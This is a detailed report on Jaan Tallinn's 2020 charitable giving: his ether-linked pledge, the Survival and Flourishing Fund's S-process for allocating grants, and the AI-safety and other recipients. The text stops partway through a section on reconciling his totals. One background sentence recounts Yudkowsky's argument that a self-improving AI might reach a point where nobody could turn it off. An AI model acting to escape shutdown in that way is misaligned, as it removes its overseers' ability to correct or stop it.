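# Jaan Tallinn's 2020 philanthropy report: how much he gave, through which channels and to whom

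## Tallinn's earlier giving and the pledge for 2020 to 2024

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, reported on 27 April 2021 that he had made $4.3 million of "endpoint grants" in 2020, about twice the minimum he had promised for the year. He wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* that most of the money went through the grant rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which evaluates applications and recommends grants to donors.

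Tallinn posted this on the discussion site LessWrong, in two sentences, for readers who already knew about the pledge and the fund. SFF had started in 2019 and he made the pledge in 2020, but he had been giving to the same cause for about a decade.

### Skype, cryptocurrency and existential risk

Tallinn was one of the engineers behind Kazaa, a file-sharing program of the early 2000s, and then helped build Skype, which used similar peer-to-peer technology. Kahn (2020) reported in the Fortune article *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn put his Skype money into European technology start-ups. He was an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google's parent now owns. He told CNBC, in an interview that NBC Chicago also carried, that by late 2020 he had invested around £100 million in 100 to 200 companies. Kahn repeated another business publication's estimate that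 Tallinn was worth $900 million in 2019. This estimate is best read as an order of magnitude, because Tallinn held so much in assets whose prices can double within a year.

Cryptocurrency was the main such asset. Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in it and preferred to give it away directly, because selling it first would have incurred capital gains tax and left less to give. Kahn's example was Tallinn's support for Faculty, a London AI company, to work on the safety of present-day systems. He gave it 350 ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network) in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $434,000 and $316,000 at the time. A few months later he told Müür (2021), in *Interview with Jaan Tallinn*, that DeepMind was his most prominent success but that "the most ridiculous investments tend to be in crypto space".

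He gives mainly to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Kahn traced the concern to Tallinn's time as an investor in DeepMind. In 2018 Tallinn himself gave a different account, saying it came from the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky's argument was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system able to improve its own design uses each improvement to make the next and might reach a point where nobody could turn it off. Tallinn said he had looked for a mistake in the argument and hadn't found one. By 2018 he also took seriously a slower scenario, in which AI systems never come to understand themselves but still displace humans as the best planners.

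Tallinn ranks synthetic biology as the greatest danger after AI, with both ahead of climate change and nuclear weapons. According to a 2021 Future of Life Institute newsletter, he also puts AI first because he regards it as the one technology that, if people get it right, would let them fix the others. When a commenter on the 2020 overview asked whether he had lost interest in research on ageing, Tallinn answered that he had always considered human life extension less important than "civilisation's life extension" but was happy to support both.

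He also co-founded two organisations in this field, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. His donations later funded grants to both.

### From BERI to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

For years Tallinn gave seed money to people he thought capable and well-intentioned, then gave more if they stayed and became productive. By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. In 2017 he decided to give more. His reasoning, which he called half-joking, was that the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, so there was little point in having the most money when money stopped mattering. Giving larger sums took more staff work than one donor could do, so he went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) for help.

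BERI was then a new charity. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, created it in early 2017 to give researchers on existential risk administrative and technical support. He wanted it outside any university so that it could help several groups and move faster than a university office. He asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, for $50,000 and received $14,838 from it, according to the fund's *March 2017* (2017). BERI began making grants to other organisations a few months later.

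Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the start of BERI's grants programme to 25 September 2017, when BERI announced it along with two grants of $100,000 each. One went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and the other to the Future of Life Institute. In December 2017 Tallinn donated about $5 million to the programme. For comparison, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given BERI $403,890 that July for its core staff and its work with one Berkeley research centre.

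The nine grants in Rice's list, which runs to March 2018, total $1.375 million. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, received $1 million of this: $800,000 towards a permanent venue, $100,000 for general support and $100,000 to develop a new version of LessWrong. Tallinn may not have funded the whole sum, because four of the grants came before his December gift and Rice does not identify their donor. His total support for BERI kept growing and exceeded $7 million by July 2022, including general support and collaborations, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

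The arrangement lasted about two years. On 27 August 2019, Griffes (2019), in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, shared BERI's announcement that it would hand over its role in making grants to charities from Tallinn's donations to one or more separate teams or processes. Critch, whom BERI called "instrumental" in making those grants, would oversee the handoff and probably keep advising Tallinn independently. BERI kept a smaller line of work, grants to individuals. It had run a competition for these grants with Tallinn's money in autumn 2018 and had not decided whether to ask him to fund another.

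The passage that Griffes quoted gives no reason for the hand-over. The year before, Tallinn had said that he could not easily give BERI more because his share of its funding would become too large. That may have played a part, but the announcement does not confirm it.

Within two weeks, on 9 September 2019, Habryka (2019) introduced SFF in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* as a new fund that, as he understood it, was taking over "a significant chunk" of BERI's grantmaking. He was helping to distribute $1 million to $2 million in that round. Only charities could receive the money, so other applicants had to found a charity or find one to sponsor them. By 28 January 2020, SFF had taken over most of BERI's grantmaking, according to Habryka (2020) in *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March 7th*.

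Critch, who had co-founded BERI, established the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with Tallinn's support. He also co-developed the "S-process", which SFF uses to turn evaluators' judgements into grant amounts. According to SFF, its starting money was approximately $2 million given in 2019 by BERI's programme of grants to organisations, which Tallinn's donations had funded. SFF keeps its own money in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which a sponsoring charity (here the Silicon Valley Community Foundation) pays grants on advice.

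In SFF's public list, the 20 grants it recommended in 2019 total $1.8 million: $880,000 in the third quarter and $920,000 in the fourth, slightly below the range Habryka had announced. All the money came from the donor-advised fund. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours received the most over the two rounds, $320,000, while LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality received $260,000 each. The largest grant of the fourth quarter, $160,000, went to the Longevity Research Institute, which is why the commenter in 2021 asked about research on ageing.

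The total is close enough to BERI's starting grant that the money for SFF's first year very probably came from Tallinn. He had given it to BERI, which passed it to SFF, and SFF then recommended which charities should receive it.

### What Tallinn promised

In 2020 Tallinn announced a commitment of his own in a one-sentence LessWrong post, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. He wrote "for common knowledge" that he had prepared a page explaining his philanthropic policies and making a concrete commitment for 2020 to 2024. The post included no amount or formula. Each spring from 2021 to 2025, he published a post with the previous year's result.

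The formula appears in those later posts. Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, gave his commitment as 20,000 times the minimum price of ETH in the year:

commitment for a year = 20,000 × lowest price of one ETH in that year

For 2021, when the lowest price was $718.11, this came to $14.4 million. What he measured against that sum was his endpoint grants.

Tallinn's yearly reports on the pledge use the term "endpoint grant" without explaining it. It seems to mean money that reaches an organisation doing the work, rather than an intermediary that passes it on. Without this distinction, the same dollar in the 2019 chain could count when BERI received it, again when SFF did, and a third time when it reached 80,000 Hours. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* fits this reading, since it lists administrative overhead and the development of philanthropic software separately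 from the endpoint grants. Tallinn also left delayed 2024 grants out of his count for early 2025, which suggests that a grant belongs to the year of the decision even if the payment comes later.

Some cases are unclear. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to others, so a strict reading of "endpoint" would exclude the $675,000 of Tallinn's money that SFF recommended for it in the first half of 2021. Faculty does the work itself, but it is a business, and the bitcoins Tallinn gave it in March 2020 did not come through SFF. Tallinn did not say in the 2020 overview whether his total includes this gift.

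### How the ether rule works

A pledge tied to the price of ether makes sense for someone whose wealth is mostly cryptocurrency, because the amount he owes rises and falls with his wealth. Each $100 change in the year's lowest ether price changes that amount by $2 million. If he had pledged a fixed sum in dollars, he might have to sell several times as many coins to meet it after a crash.

Using the year's lowest price makes the promise easier still to keep. A donor who sets aside 20,000 ETH on 1 January can sell it on any day of the year and cover the commitment, leaving aside tax and fees, because the sale price cannot be below the year's lowest. The final amount is unknown until 31 December, but the lowest price so far sets an upper limit on it, which can only fall as the year goes on.

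Using the year's lowest price protects Tallinn but reduces the sum guaranteed to recipients. If ether traded at $500 all year except for one day at $200, the commitment would be $4 million, although the same coins would have fetched $10 million on any other day. In mid-November 2020, Kahn noted that ether had risen 144% since the start of the year, to about 2.4 times its January level. The year's lowest price cannot have been above that January level, so 20,000 ETH at the November price was worth at least 2.4 times what the rule required of Tallinn. An average price over the year would have tracked his wealth more closely, but he could then have owed more than the coins would bring if he sold them when the price was low.

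The pledge is also only loosely tied to his wealth. The formula excludes bitcoin and start-up shares, and its multiplier stays at 20,000 however much ether he owns. The pledge therefore commits him to a minimum that moves with one market price, rather than to a particular share of his fortune.

The pledge came to $42 million only for 2024, when the lowest price of ether was $2,100. Some secondary accounts mistakenly describe it as "$42 million annually", but Tallinn never promised a constant yearly sum of that size.

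## How the two grant rounds of 2020 allocated the money

Tallinn's pledge set a minimum for 2020 but did not specify the recipients. He allocated most of the money through the S-process (short for "simulation process"), which SFF ran twice that year. Recommenders evaluated the applications and expressed their opinions as numbers. The donors, called funders, specified numerically how much they wanted to rely on each recommender, and a spreadsheet calculated the grants.

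Three funders took part in both rounds: Tallinn, SFF itself and Jed McCaleb, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar.

### From application to grant

Habryka posted the call for first-round applications in January 2020, with a deadline of 7 March. The *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) set a deadline of 5 September for the second round, and SFF planned to distribute the money in December.

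The form for the second round, *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020), asked each organisation for a "base" amount that it was fairly confident it would use over at least a year. Applicants could add a larger "ambitious" request. They had to say roughly how much money they already had for the same plan, which other donors they were approaching and which had turned them down. They also had to say whether SFF should consider a smaller grant and, if so, how their plans would change with, for example, half the base amount.

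These answers help a recommender estimate how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. In the S-process, recommenders express this estimate as a curve called the marginal value function. According to SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), they specified a function for each application and adjusted it as they talked to one another.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who served as a recommender in the second round of 2021, has described what he entered. His account is of a later round, by which time SFF had moved from a spreadsheet to an app. For each applicant he set the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars that would be of any use, and how far the curve between those two points bent away from a straight line. The 2020 form told applicants to expect "one to three numbers" from each reviewer who chose to evaluate them, so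 the inputs were probably much the same. With a straight line, the rule is:

value of the next dollar = value of the first dollar × (1 − amount already received ÷ largest useful amount)

If an applicant can use $200,000 at most and has already received $100,000, the next dollar is worth half as much as the first.

In Mowshowitz's round, the recommenders met four times, for hours at a time, and spent many more hours reading and talking to applicants. They could revise their numbers until late in the final meeting. They could also put a value on a fictitious applicant called "hold", which stood for returning money to the funders for a future round.

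Each funder similarly specified a value function for deferring to each recommender. In effect, it described how much the funder valued the first dollar that recommender directed and how quickly the value of further dollars fell. A funder who trusted one recommender most would send the first dollars through that person, then turn to the others as the value of that person's next dollar fell. In Mowshowitz's round, the most influential recommender directed about twice as much money as the least influential.

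The simulation then combined the two sets of curves. In the 2021 version, virtual stand-ins for the recommenders took turns assigning $1,000 to the applicant with the highest marginal value on their recommender's curves, until the money ran out. Each $1,000 moved the applicant along everyone's curves, so a recommender whose favourite had already received plenty from someone else would spend more on their next choice. Funders and recommenders could change the numbers and see which grants would change before anyone paid anything.

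Funders could still make final adjustments to the amounts. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and helped build the S-process, defended this feature in a conversation that Austin Chen published in 2026. He said it lets funders see where an extra million dollars would go before they commit it, and withdraw if the recommenders' reasoning looks poor. He also wanted funders to watch for recommenders who game the process by ranking a popular applicant low because others would probably fund it.

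Each recommender could also veto the round's official endorsement of a grant. The funder could still make the grant, but SFF would leave it off the round's list. SFF promised to eventually publish all its own grants on its homepage, endorsed or not. It made no such promise for Tallinn's or McCaleb's grants, so the public record may omit some that they made because of what they learned in a round.

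### An invented example

In an invented example, a recommender has $100,000 to divide between two applicants, A and B. The recommender values the first dollar to A at 1.0 and each further dollar at less, falling in a straight line to 0 at $100,000. For B, the value starts at 0.6 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $120,000.

The first $40,000 all goes to A, because only then does A's next dollar fall to 0.6, level with B's first. From that point they share. Each further $10,000 lowers A's value by 0.1 and B's by 0.05, so B gets two dollars for every one that goes to A. The remaining $60,000 splits into $20,000 for A and $40,000 for B. A ends with $60,000 and B with $40,000, and the next dollar is worth the same to both:

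A: 1.0 × (1 − 60,000 ÷ 100,000) = 0.4

B: 0.6 × (1 − 40,000 ÷ 120,000) = 0.4

If the two values differed, the recommender could do better by moving a dollar from the lower to the higher.

A second recommender in this example has $50,000 and sees value only in applicant C. This recommender values the first dollar given to C at 1.0, and the value of further dollars falls to 0 at $100,000. C gets the whole $50,000, although the first recommender rated C at zero.

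A committee that averaged its members' curves would give C less. If it spent the same $150,000 and counted the first recommender double, since that person has twice the money, A would get $66,000, B $52,000 and C $32,000. The committee's split would also depend on how generously each member scores. If the second recommender had written 0.5 for C's first dollar, C would get only about $3,000 from the committee but still $50,000 from the S-process. In the S-process, only the ratios between a recommender's own scores affect how that person's money is divided, so recommenders gain nothing by inflating all their scores.

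In 2020, three funders, each with their own curves, determined how much money went through each of six recommenders, so the fixed split between the two recommenders is a simplification.

### The two rounds by funder

SFF's public record lists each grant with its funder. The sums below are recommended grants, which can differ from what a donor eventually paid.

| Funder | First half of 2020 | Second half of 2020 | Both rounds |
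|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $920,000 | $2,705,000 | $3,625,000 |
| SFF | $650,000 | $650,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $1,820,000 | $3,605,000 | $5,425,000 |

Tallinn supplied half the money in the first round and three-quarters in the second. The other two funders, SFF and McCaleb, each gave the same total in both rounds, so the whole increase of $1,785,000 came from him. SFF's second-round grants were in odd amounts such as $23,000 and $37,000, yet they added up to exactly $650,000, the same as its first-round total. This suggests that SFF had a fixed budget, and McCaleb's matching totals suggest the same for him. Tallinn seems to have decided how large the round would be.

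Both rounds gave out more than SFF had told applicants to expect. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page lists $1.82 million for the first half of the year, against an estimate of $0.8 million to $1.5 million, and $3.625 million for the second half, against an estimate of $2.5 million to $3 million. If the second estimate covered all three funders and the other two had already settled on $900,000 between them, SFF expected $1.6 million to $2.1 million from Tallinn, and he gave at least $600,000 more than that.

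SFF announced $3.625 million for the second half, $20,000 more than the sum of the listed grants. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because rounding 29 grants to the nearest thousand could change the total by at most $14,500. SFF had warned that it might add grants to the list later or that some might fall through, which may explain the difference. The announced figure also equals Tallinn's total for the two rounds together, apparently by coincidence, so the two are easy to confuse.

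SFF recommended $1.3 million from its own money in 2020, although its 2019 grants had used up most of what it started with. More money must have come in, unless the account earned an unusually good return. If Tallinn provided it, he paid for more of these rounds than the table shows.

Tallinn had also funded grants in his own name before 2020, while McCaleb was new that year. SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists 15 grants from Tallinn, totalling $1.09 million, alongside those from SFF's account. SFF's main grant list omits Tallinn's grants.

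Six recommenders served in the second half of 2020. Two of them, Habryka and the software engineer Eric Rogstad, agreed to let SFF publish their names. Both had also served in the last quarter of 2019, along with Andrew Critch, Alex Flint, Alex Zhu and a sixth recommender whose name is not public. Some of these people may also have served in the first half of 2020, but the membership changes regularly, so it isn't possible to tell from these lists who did.

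### Criticism of the design and its management

SFF says openly that its process favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that everyone would support. There is a decent case for this bias, because a new or strange project may make sense to only one recommender, and a committee that needed general agreement would keep funding the same safe organisations.

The drawback is that the most optimistic recommender has the most say over each applicant. Everyone's estimates contain errors, and the highest of six estimates is more likely than the others to be too high, so the process will tend to overfund projects whose value is hard to judge. Discussion helps, because a sceptic can talk an enthusiast down, and so do the funders' final adjustments, if the funders look closely. The veto is a weaker check because it withholds only the endorsement, not the money. A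 recommender who thinks a project is harmful cannot cancel somebody else's allocation to it.

Mowshowitz found that to get a grant in his round, an applicant mostly had to persuade one recommender that funding it was better than doing nothing. He thought there was too much money for the number of good applicants that recommenders could readily identify, and that any recommender given the whole $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part. The 2020 rounds were much smaller, so competition may have been stiffer.

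He also objected to what the process rewards. His advice for applicants who simply wanted money was to apply, since applying took little effort and the average grant was large, and to ask for a lot. By default, the app assumed that the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. If an applicant had a credible use for $1 million, a dollar at the $500,000 mark was still rated half as valuable as the first. If it asked for $100,000 and could use no more, the value fell so fast that it would struggle to get even that. Recommenders could adjust the curve to compensate, but Mowshowitz did not think they did so enough.

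In the invented example, if B persuades the recommender that it could use $240,000 instead of $120,000, and nothing else changes, B's grant rises from $40,000 to $48,000 and A's falls to $52,000. This happens even though B's first dollar is worth no more than before.

The 2020 form asked about existing funds and about confidence in the spending plan, which makes it harder to pad a request, but it also invited an "ambitious" figure that a recommender could take as the end of the curve. Mowshowitz also worried that organisations that win large grants feel pressure to spend them, because unspent money makes the next request harder to justify, and so grow past the size at which they work well.

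The rest of his advice was about appearances. He said applicants did better if they fitted a familiar cause, knew the right people without creating a formal conflict of interest, and avoided anything that made evaluators uncomfortable. Most of the money in his round went to organisations whose application titles explicitly linked them to effective altruism, even though SFF has no formal tie to that movement. He praised his fellow recommenders as honest and hard-working, and thought most of them shared the movement's way of thinking. This part of the criticism is about who the recommenders are, so a different formula would not fix it.

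Habryka told Chen in 2026 that he was proud of the S-process but objected to how SFF was managed, saying it had become "risk averse and opinionated" about which grants it allowed. He said SFF had adopted a rule permanently barring anyone who seemed to advocate violence, even through a joke by a fictional character, and he expected the rule to make people afraid to speak. He said SFF had also stopped advocacy organisations from receiving speculation grants, which are early payments that trusted individuals can approve before a round finishes. He estimated that this affected about 25 organisations and delayed between $3 million and $10 million.

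He also found the application needlessly difficult and thought it "insane" that SFF wanted every recommender to read every application, when specialists could divide them up. Chen, who had himself applied, called the application the most complicated he had ever seen, though he liked that the grants came without restrictions. The reading rule, at least, seems to be newer than 2020, when the form mentioned reviewers who chose to evaluate an application.

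Habryka was planning a rival platform when he said this, and LessWrong has received SFF grants, so he is informed about SFF but not neutral. The closest thing to a reply is an update by Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company behind SFF's software and operations. SFF says the update covers improvements to the process and the company's attitude to "risk and autonomy". Habryka discussed both subjects, but SFF's description does not mention him.

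By 2026, applicants normally needed a speculation grant to enter a round. SFF had also split the main round into three tracks, with six, three and three recommenders, and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) had already introduced a simulated recommender that averages all the others. It also used asterisks to mark grants that a recommender publicly opposed, whereas in the 2020 rounds a veto could keep such grants off the list.

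## Which organisations received the 2020 grants

In 2020 SFF recommended 29 grants from Tallinn to 25 recipients. The two largest recipients were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Together they received about 44% of his $3,625,000, and the top four received about 63%.

The table adds up the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list, in thousands of dollars. BERI's row includes $20,000 for its collaboration with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

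| Recipient | Tallinn, first half | Tallinn, second half | Tallinn, total | SFF | McCaleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 280 | 543 | 823 | 20 | 40 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | – | 779 | 779 | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 347 | 377 | 123 | 10 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 90 | 209 | 299 | – | 50 |
| BERI | 20 | 247 | 267 | – | – |
| Topos Institute | – | 151 | 151 | – | 144 |
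| The Future Society | 130 | – | 130 | 37 | 30 |
| LessWrong | 110 | – | 110 | 290 | 30 |
| Median Group | – | 98 | 98 | – | – |
| Leverage Research | 80 | – | 80 | – | – |
| Modeling Cooperation | – | 74 | 74 | – | – |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | – | 69 | 69 | – | 56 |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | 60 | – | 60 | 120 | 20 |
| Rethink Priorities | – | 57 | 57 | – | – |
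| AI Impacts | 40 | – | 40 | – | 20 |
| 80,000 Hours | 30 | – | 30 | 120 | 30 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, scholars programme | – | 30 | 30 | 218 | – |
| Milan Griffes, for a degree | 30 | – | 30 | – | – |
| RadicalxChange Foundation | – | 26 | 26 | – | 13 |
| The Roots of Progress | – | 21 | 21 | – | 14 |
| AI, Ethics and Society conference | – | 20 | 20 | – | – |
| Center for Applied Rationality | – | 19 | 19 | 212 | 23 |
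| Effective Thesis | – | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| Convergence Analysis | 10 | – | 10 | – | – |
| Metamorphic Group | 10 | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| Total | 920 | 2,705 | 3,625 | 1,140 | 490 |

The 17 recipients ranked below LessWrong together received 19% of Tallinn's money. Much of the concentration at the top comes from one grant of $779,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in the second round. The center had received nothing in the first round, and its grant equals 44% of the increase in Tallinn's giving between the rounds.

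The other two funders also supported five organisations that got nothing from Tallinn. SFF gave $58,000 to the Center for Innovative Governance Research, which promotes new self-governing cities, $44,000 to the Center for Election Science, $37,000 to Generation Pledge and $21,000 to the Center for Applied Utilitarianism. McCaleb gave $10,000 to the Future of Humanity Foundation, which supported Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

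The list seems to be $20,000 short for MIRI. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports a second-round award of $563,000 and total SFF support of $903,000 for the year, but MIRI's listed grants add up to $883,000. This difference very probably explains the $20,000 gap between SFF's announced and listed totals for the second round. Tallinn probably supplied the extra $20,000, because the other two funders seem to have had fixed budgets.

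### Shares by field

| Field | Recipients | Tallinn's grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | MIRI, Center for Human-Compatible AI | $1,602,000 | 44% |
| AI policy and strategy | Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, Modeling Cooperation, AI Impacts, AI, Ethics and Society conference | $641,000 | 18% |
| Wider catastrophic-risk research | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, BERI, Median Group, Stanford initiative, Future of Humanity Institute, Convergence Analysis | $773,000 | 21% |
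| Community projects | LessWrong, Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, Rethink Priorities, 80,000 Hours, Center for Applied Rationality, Effective Thesis | $291,000 | 8% |
| Other | Topos Institute, Leverage Research, Griffes, RadicalxChange, The Roots of Progress, Metamorphic Group | $318,000 | 9% |

Several of these placements are debatable. The Future of Life Institute works mostly on AI but also on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Counting it under wider catastrophic-risk research instead would lower AI policy's share to 7% and raise the wider field's to 32%. BERI is in the wider field because it helps several kinds of university groups, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute builds forecasting tools and Rethink Priorities does research for donors, but both mainly serve the effective altruism community.

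The Topos Institute is the hardest to classify. It develops applied category theory, a branch of mathematics about how systems fit together, and hopes this will make technology safer. Counting it as technical AI safety would raise that field's share to 48%.

Tallinn's own grants also show only part of what the rounds funded. About 62% of the $1.3 million from SFF's account went to community projects. If that money also came from Tallinn, which is plausible but unconfirmed for 2020, community projects received 22% of his combined giving and technical AI safety received 33%.

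### What the main recipients were working on

Since 2017, MIRI had put most of its effort into finding new foundations for AI that could be aligned, or made to pursue the goals people intend. It hoped to avoid gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments by which most current systems learn. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in December 2020 that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work, and Soares couldn't tell whether the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory was to blame.

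MIRI kept most of its research private but published some. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

SFF's second-round money was due in the same month as Soares's statement, but this doesn't mean that the recommenders made a mistake. Applications had closed in September, and the grant was for general support. MIRI also didn't depend on it. SFF's $903,000 covered about 12% of the slightly more than $7.4 million that MIRI expected to spend that year, and Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million.

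MIRI later changed course more sharply. According to a passage quoted in *miri 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They preferred a worldwide halt to building powerful AI until people could enhance human intelligence. SFF's list shows no grants to MIRI for its own work from 2021 to 2023. It shows $54,000 in 2024 and a matching pledge of $1,607,000 in 2025, payable only if MIRI raised money elsewhere.

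The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Much of its research is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want from what they do. In 2020 its researchers improved a model of human choice so that a machine would treat driving at 41 and 41.1 miles per hour as nearly the same option. Critch, who worked there, and David Krueger wrote a long research agenda on how AI could threaten human survival. In the first half of 2021, Tallinn gave $898,000 for Critch's work at the centre and $1 million for Krueger's research group at Cambridge. From 2021 to 2023 he gave the centre about $1 million more through BERI.

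The Future of Life Institute campaigned on AI policy and ran an AI alignment podcast, which hosted two MIRI researchers in 2020. By the second half of 2023 it had become a donor itself, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed it as a funder alongside Tallinn. Its grants in that round included $365,000 to The Future Society, an AI governance think tank that Tallinn had supported in 2020.

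The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, studies AI alongside dangers such as nuclear war. Its 2020 grants from Tallinn were unusually large. Its three later grants from him, in 2021, 2022 and 2024, total only $116,000. BERI continued to help university researchers, and now also receives grants on behalf of projects that have no charity of their own, such as the Oxford China Policy Lab.

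Every 2020 grant was for general support except the two to the Topos Institute, which SFF described as "conditional support" without listing the conditions. Tallinn gave the institute about $2.4 million more between 2021 and 2025, not counting matching pledges. Of that, $300,000 was for software called CatColab.

Tallinn's funding for LessWrong grew the most. Habryka's team, which ran the discussion site, later renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure and broadened its work. SFF lists about $7.5 million in general support from Tallinn for LessWrong and Lightcone from 2021 to 2025, again excluding matching pledges, compared with $110,000 in 2020.

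Among the smaller recipients, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. A programme that began at the Stanford initiative became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and received $639,000 from Tallinn in 2024.

These later grants are weak evidence that the 2020 money did any good. A group may keep winning grants because it does good work or because the recommenders already know it, and SFF collects little information that would help distinguish the two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells applicants that it generally "does not track grantee activity after a grant", although the charity or company that pays the grant may ask for a report.

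### Unusual grants and the question about longevity

A few of the 2020 grants have no obvious link to existential risk. Leverage Research, which received $80,000, studied psychology and the history of science. SFF lists no later grants to it, but in 2026 Tallinn gave $21,000 to a project called *The Inside Story of Leverage Research 1.0*. Griffes, who had shared BERI's hand-over announcement in 2019, received $30,000 towards a master's degree in mental health. SFF could fund only charities, so the money went to Johns Hopkins University. Grants also went to The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford's project on the history of technology and industry, and to RadicalxChange, which promotes new ways of voting and sharing property.

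These small grants are what one would expect from a process that lets a single enthusiastic recommender direct money. SFF published no reasons for individual grants.

The reader who asked Tallinn about longevity had noticed that the Longevity Research Institute received nothing in 2020. In the last quarter of 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had listed $140,000 for the institute from Tallinn himself and $160,000 from the fund's own account. The combined $300,000 was the most that any organisation received in that round.

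Tallinn ranked life extension below existential risk but supported both, and he told the reader that the two causes "don't compete much for talent". He believed the institute simply hadn't applied to the more recent rounds.

His later giving fits this answer. He gave $103,000 to the European Biostasis Foundation in 2021 and $220,000 to the Vitalism Charity Project in 2025, both of which aim to extend human life. An organisation's absence from the 2020 list is poor evidence that the recommenders turned it down. For example, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters received $140,000 in the last quarter of 2019, nothing in 2020, and more than $1.1 million from Tallinn in 2021.

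### Overlapping roles and conflicts of interest

The people who ran and funded the process had close ties to many of the recipients. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, to which he gave $377,000, and the Cambridge centre that benefited from one of the BERI grants.

Critch had more such ties. Besides establishing SFF, he had co-founded BERI and the Center for Applied Rationality, worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and been a research fellow at MIRI. These four organisations received $1,888,000, or 52%, of Tallinn's money. But a past fellowship is a much weaker tie than a current job, and it isn't clear that Critch evaluated any of these applications. He was a recommender in late 2019 but is not one of the two recommenders SFF named for the second round of 2020.

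Habryka ran LessWrong, which received $430,000 from the three funders in 2020. He is known to have served in the second round, but all of LessWrong's money came in the first. The Center for Applied Rationality, which formally received LessWrong's grants on its behalf, got $254,000 in the second round for its own general support.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund set out no rule on recusal or disclosure when it announced the results of the second round, and it let recommenders and funders talk outside the process as much as they liked. Its application form asked for an organisation chart and anonymised salaries, but didn't ask about personal or professional ties to the people evaluating the application.

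SFF may still have had rules it didn't publish. In a 2021 discussion, *the survival and flourishing fund grant applications open*, someone who had taken part in the process recalled "disclosure and conflict of interest policies" but didn't say which year they applied to.

The rules were certainly in place by Mowshowitz's round, in the second half of 2021. Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and voted on each one. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't join the discussion or direct money to the applicant. Habryka was a recommender in that round too, and Lightcone received $880,000, so under this rule the money had to come through other recommenders.

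Recusal hurts an applicant's chances less in the S-process than in a committee vote, because one other enthusiastic recommender is enough to secure a grant. It doesn't address friendships and shared assumptions among the remaining recommenders, which are harder to declare.

None of this is evidence of misconduct. Tallinn was free to give his own money to an institute he had co-founded, and in a field this small, the people best able to judge an application have often worked with the applicant. But outsiders can't check how anyone handled these ties in 2020, because two-thirds of the second-round recommenders were anonymous.

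The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since named more of its recommenders. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) identifies nine of twelve. Two of them, Soares and Malo Bourgon, were leaders of MIRI, which received its $1.6 million matching pledge in that round.

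## The reported total and the pledge, 2020 to 2024

The 2020 grants attributed to Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list total $3,625,000. His own figure for the year is $4.3 million, about $675,000 more.

In his April 2021 post, Tallinn pointed readers to his updated philanthropy page but didn't break the total down by channel. He described the total as about twice his minimum commitment without giving the commitment's dollar value, which he stated in every later report.

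### Where the other $675,000 might have come from

The gap is approximate because Tallinn rounded his total. The true figure could be anywhere from $4.25 million to $4.35 million. If he also supplied the $20,000 that seems to be missing from MIRI's listed grants, the gap is $20,000 smaller.

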